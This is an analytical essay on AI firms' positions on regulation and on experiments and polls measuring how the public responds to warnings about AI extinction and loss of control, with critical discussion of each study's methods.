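In 2023 Altman and Amodei both asked the Senate for regulation. Amodei's testimony, as The American Conservative quotes it, stressed misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so it was not mainly a takeover warning. A year later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which focused on the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it qualified support. Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own company.

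OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with a sincere request for regulation. It is also hard to reconcile with the capture argument, which predicts that a market leader will welcome costly safety rules. A defender of that argument could reply that OpenAI wanted federal rules it could help write. That may be right, but if support for a rule and opposition to it both count as evidence of capture, the argument no longer predicts anything.

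The evidence from 2026 is just as mixed. When Nvidia organised a letter in defence of open models, OpenAI and Google signed it, against the interest critics attribute to them. But Masnick reports that they signed days late, after people had noticed their absence. Musk, whose company Sacks does not count as part of the frontier, endorsed a plan that would supposedly entrench the leaders. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

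Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If the figure is correct, Anthropic is doing more than making promises, but an evaluator paid that much by the company it examines is not very independent. The magazine also alleges that a funder of METR, the evaluator Amodei named in his essay, has family ties to Anthropic's leadership, though it notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

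In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would restrict the leading companies first. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not. Mowshowitz distrusts Anthropic because he takes the warning seriously. He fears superintelligence and considers even the company's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

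### One accusation with opposite aims

O'Sullivan and Karpf accuse the AI companies of self-interest because they want democratic governments to control the companies more firmly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and then propose a structure for safety talks. Sacks and Erickson make nearly the same charge to argue against a new approval process. The Dossier, which also refers to a cartel, reports that Vice-President JD Vance called the companies' campaign a possible "Trojan horse" for incumbents. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times in Beijing saw a scheme to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

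Some of the accusers have products to protect. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* points out that Mark Zuckerberg warned of regulatory capture while defending a position that protects Meta's open models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted the letter on open models, and his company sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. Having a commercial interest does not make the accusers wrong about Anthropic or Anthropic wrong about AI.

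An argument for tighter control of AI companies has thus become an argument for leaving them alone. Critics see the same kind of repurposing in the warnings themselves. Erickson may not have borrowed the argument from AlgorithmWatch, however. His examples are airlines and health insurers, which suggests that he drew on an older conservative complaint about regulation.

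## Experiments and surveys on what the public takes from these messages

Critics charge that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Researchers can test whether this is true of readers by showing people different news stories and comparing their answers. They have used similar methods to study which warnings make people want to act and whether describing AI in human terms matters. Polls and search records cover many more people, but it is harder to tell from them what changed anyone's mind.

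### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each followed by the opening lines of the story. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

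Participants then rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Judgement | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
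| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger final experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so one borderline result is weak evidence of distraction.

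This is good evidence against the idea that readers who learn to fear extinction stop caring about biased software, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could call every risk serious without choosing among them, whereas a parliament with time for one bill has to choose. Kayser-Bril's complaint about the European Commission concerned that kind of choice, so no survey of ordinary readers can settle it.

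### Messages that motivate and messages that inform

Campaigners want to know which warnings will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

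Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to them and placed them fourth.

The method measures only relative appeal. Participants had to choose a most and a least compelling message whether they would sign a petition on all four subjects or on none, so existential risk could have come last even if its messages persuaded many people. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a representative, so it is also unclear how much the ranking would matter in a real campaign.

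Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could shift its average considerably. The mental health theme scored well below zero because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

The researchers also advocate the approach they tested. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and argue that campaigners should first mobilise people around everyday harms. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with a takeover. But they concede that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case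 of AI, and ranking messages cannot provide it. According to the summary on the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* page, their strategy creates the conditions for successful regulatory change. In the paper's limitations section, they are more cautious and warn that such campaigns may stall at measures like parental controls for chatbots.

The advocacy of Trippenbach and colleagues is a reason to repeat the test independently, but it does not obviously explain the result. They take the risk of extinction seriously, yet the result was unfavorable to the message that states that risk most directly.

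The Philadelphia Inquirer may have been referring to this test when it wrote that existential risk ranks lowest among the public's concerns about AI. If so, it changed the finding, because respondents judged which messages were compelling, not which dangers worried them most.

A message can also motivate people without informing them. A parent who signs a petition after reading about chatbots and children may have learned nothing about how an AI system could escape human control. To measure what people learned, Trippenbach and colleagues would have had to ask them afterwards what might act, how, and with what result. Jobs, the most motivating theme, had a similar weakness, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about them but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

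### Human-like wording and frightening content

Critics of AI coverage often object to sentences in which a machine "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from US residents, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. They dropped those who did badly on a reading test, which left 815.

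Four groups each read a neutral explanation of either language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or mechanical terms. They read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the mechanical one.

The researchers compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. Across both technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI could match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on fear of losing control was also inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible.

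A fifth group of 97 people read the study's "Doomsday packet", a set of excerpts about catastrophic risks. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change), and their confidence in safety testing fell (with a factor of about 37). The results were inconclusive on whether they became more afraid that humans would lose control of AI.

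The Doomsday group was about half the size of the others, which made changes harder to detect. The questions on control and safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of any shift in answers. The paper claims strong evidence that this group went on to describe a chatbot in more human terms, but the Bayes factor for that result (2.671) is lower than one the paper calls weak (2.893), so one of the labels or numbers must be wrong.

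On this evidence, a newspaper's choice of subject matters more than its choice of verbs. This doesn't mean that a headline about a "rogue" AI is harmless, because Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the substance of their texts the same, and "rogue" can suggest a motive as well as a human-like mind.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, whose advice to speak plainly about extinction appears earlier, helped measure the effect of doing so. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys that 89 of the roughly 180 people present completed before and after the event.

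The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

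People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its initial estimates were far higher than those of specialists. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question, without the clause about unimpeded development, gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to shift upwards than if they were equally likely to shift either way. That makes chance an unlikely explanation,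 but people who felt they ought to agree with the speaker would produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and note that anonymity reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The result is still useful to campaigners, because a blunt talk did not drive this audience away from the idea. But such a talk might not work on people who would never have come to hear it.

### Concern, salience and understanding

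Pollsters can measure at least three things about how people see a danger: concern, which is how worried they say they are when asked; salience, which is how high they rank it among the problems they care about; and understanding, which is whether they could explain what it is. A person can have a lot of one and very little of the others.

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. According to the paper, about 60 per cent in this and other polls were also concerned about loss of control. But when people ranked the world's problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Loss of control thus worried about as many people as jobs did,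 even though extinction messages did much worse than job messages in the American test four months later.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, shows the same gap more directly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

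"Don't care" overstates this result, since voters could pick only two issues and may care about a third. Someone who puts the cost of living and health care first may also think that politicians can't do anything about AI. Still, it seems unlikely that many of these voters expected to die soon and ranked that below their other concerns. Some may have meant extinction in a distant century, or agreed with a statement they had not thought much about.

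Internet searches roughly measure what people look into without a pollster's prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and were otherwise very rare. The Bletchley Park summit made little difference. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only then.

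This record may understate people's interest, because "AI extinction" is a phrase specialists use. A frightened reader might instead search for the name of the person who gave the warning, or ask whether AI will kill us. The record also ends a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it can't show whether the events of 2026 changed the pattern.

### Polls after the summer of 2026

Americans were already wary of AI before the break-in at Hugging Face. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. Forty-two per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, 17 per cent expected a positive one, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had worsened that year, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

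In September, several pollsters asked about human survival. Politico polled 2,064 adults within a week of Coxon's post, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes an earlier Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025.

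| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
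| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The survey questions differ too much to show whether fear of extinction rose or fell. The figure halves over the eight months between the first two rows and nearly triples over the four months between the second and the last, but people can be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely.

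Better evidence of change comes from questions that pollsters repeated. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent said more harm, almost the same as in March. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39 per cent thought AI had a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That rise is within the usual margin of error for two polls of that size. Neither question covered fear of a takeover, which the summer's events may still have increased.

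News reports somewhat exaggerated the results of the Politico poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reaches a majority only by combining all three answers in the table. The most common of these was "moderate", and people who see a moderate risk are not usually terrified. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is more accurate, but the line below it says that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk. Only 26 per cent chose that answer, while 63 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk.

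Wording also affects support for remedies, so campaigners for a pause and for a race could each accurately quote a poll in their favour. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said that safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the world, and 23 per cent said the reverse. Many people seem to want both safety and a lead, and give a clear priority only when a pollster makes them choose.

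Nearly all of this evidence is American. A survey of nine European countries, described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, found that people use AI, see its benefits and want it regulated rather than banned.

### What people mean by losing control

The Yahoo News poll found that 63 per cent of respondents thought AI would probably become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, which is close to a takeover researcher's wording. But respondents could agree with that statement without having a particular scenario in mind. One might be imagining a machine that resists being switched off, while another might fear an employer's software or a handful of billionaires.

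Quinnipiac came closest to separating these fears by asking whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. At least 40 per cent of American adults (73 minus 33) were therefore concerned about survival without naming AI agents as the greater danger. For them, "AI could threaten human survival" may call to mind a government or terrorist misusing AI rather than an AI takeover. CBS News found the same order, with most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

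In the CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that in an April Fox News poll of voters, 63 per cent thought AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent thought it helped, while 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation and 21 per cent thought it helped. Some people may dislike AI in general and express that dislike whatever the pollster asks.

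The ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's final experiment also suggest that people do not always take existential risk literally. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the two about equally for impact, even though human extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program. They may have given both high scores, which left little room on the ten-point scale to rate extinction higher, or they may have read "existential" outcomes as another kind of serious social problem.

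Open-ended answers would help most, but few have been published. The nearest equivalent is the Seismic Foundation's focus groups with politically active, well-educated city dwellers who use AI and worry about their jobs. Participants described AI's effects on the economy as part of a wider loss of control. One from Florida said that capitalism depends on exploiting cheap labour, and one from Illinois complained that rich "tech bros" see only money and want to put AI into everything. Both were describing powerlessness against other people rather than against AI. A few remarks from one type of voter cannot show what the public as a whole means by "loss of control", but they do show that the phrase can refer to something quite unlike the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

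Better understanding would not necessarily make people calmer. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments from a list of 71, including AI regarding humans as a threat. Overall, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did but saw less risk and more benefit in them. Yet the paper also cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. A poll that finds widespread fear therefore doesn't show whether people have understood the warning.

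When someone says that AI might destroy humanity, pollsters could find out what that person has in mind by adding one question, "What do you think would happen?" Coders could then record who or what acts in the answer, how and when, as they would for a news article. They could also record "I don't know", which would be as informative as a detailed scenario.

### Data centres and the fear of AI

By September 2026, large majorities of Americans worried about AI and objected to data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 per cent did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. Gallup and a poll for *The Economist* each found that at least 71 per cent opposed having one in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

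The reasons people give are mostly local and practical. In the survey Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent worried about rising electricity prices. The timing also makes fear of a takeover less likely to be the main cause. Three organisations that track opinion found that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's post. Older fears about AI could have contributed, and a poll that asks about electricity will find people who worry about it. But these figures don't suggest that most opponents want to prevent a takeover.

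Lichtenberg's idea that anger about data centres prepared people to listen to Coxon is plausible, but the evidence for it is only that the anger came first. Testing it would require data on individuals, such as whether people living near a planned data centre were more likely to share the post than similar people elsewhere.

A large overlap between people who oppose data centres and people who fear human extinction would prove very little about whether the two views are linked. Suppose that 64 per cent of a population oppose rapid data-centre construction and 73 per cent fear for human survival, as in the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls. At least 37 per cent must then hold both views, because the two figures add up to 137. If the views were unrelated, about 47 per cent would hold both, so finding that nearly half the public does would not show a link.

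People can also make the same demand for different reasons. One neighbour might ask the council to reject a data centre because of her electricity bill, and another because he fears superintelligence. If the company promises to pay for its own power station, she may withdraw her objection, but he will not. If the company moves the project to another state, her problem is solved, while the development he fears is at most delayed. Pollsters could distinguish such opponents by asking whether they would accept a data centre that did not raise their bills, and whether they would still object if it were far away. The neighbours can work together in the meantime, as some advocates of a broad coalition hope, but counting everyone at the council meeting would overstate how many people fear an AI takeover.

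### The effect of years of coverage

The experiments measured what people thought within minutes or hours of reading or hearing a message. Readers have now seen warnings about AI in the news for more than three years, and the effect of a single exposure is a poor guide to the effect of years of repeated exposure.

The effect of repeated warnings depends heavily on how fast each increase in concern fades. Suppose one set of headlines raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as in Hoes and Gilardi's final experiment, and a person reads a similar set every week. If half of the accumulated effect disappears between one week and the next, concern will never rise by more than 0.5 points. If none of it disappears, a person who starts at the bottom of the scale will reach the top in 16 weeks. Real readers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and they may also get bored or stop believing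 warnings that seem not to come true. Hou and colleagues suggest that human-like wording, which had little effect in one session, could matter after long exposure.

None of these experiments compared an original warning with a weakened or exaggerated retelling of it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject, Trippenbach and colleagues the theme, and Hou and colleagues the style. An experiment could give one group the forecast in *AI 2027*, with its medians and two endings, and another group a headline about doomsday in 2027, then tell both that the authors had moved their dates. It would be cheap, and it could show whether people who saw the exaggerated version trust the next warning less.

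Measuring long-term effects requires surveys that repeat the same questions for years, preferably with the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two rounds of a survey with the same core questions. The second round ended on 19 July, less than a week after the attack on Hugging Face. Further rounds could show how opinion changed after that. To find out whether news coverage caused any change, researchers would also have to record what people read, or give a randomly chosen group of them a free subscription to a newspaper that covers the subject closely.

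Even then, they could compare only people who had seen more coverage with people who had seen less. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and many of the rest had probably heard something about it from someone else.
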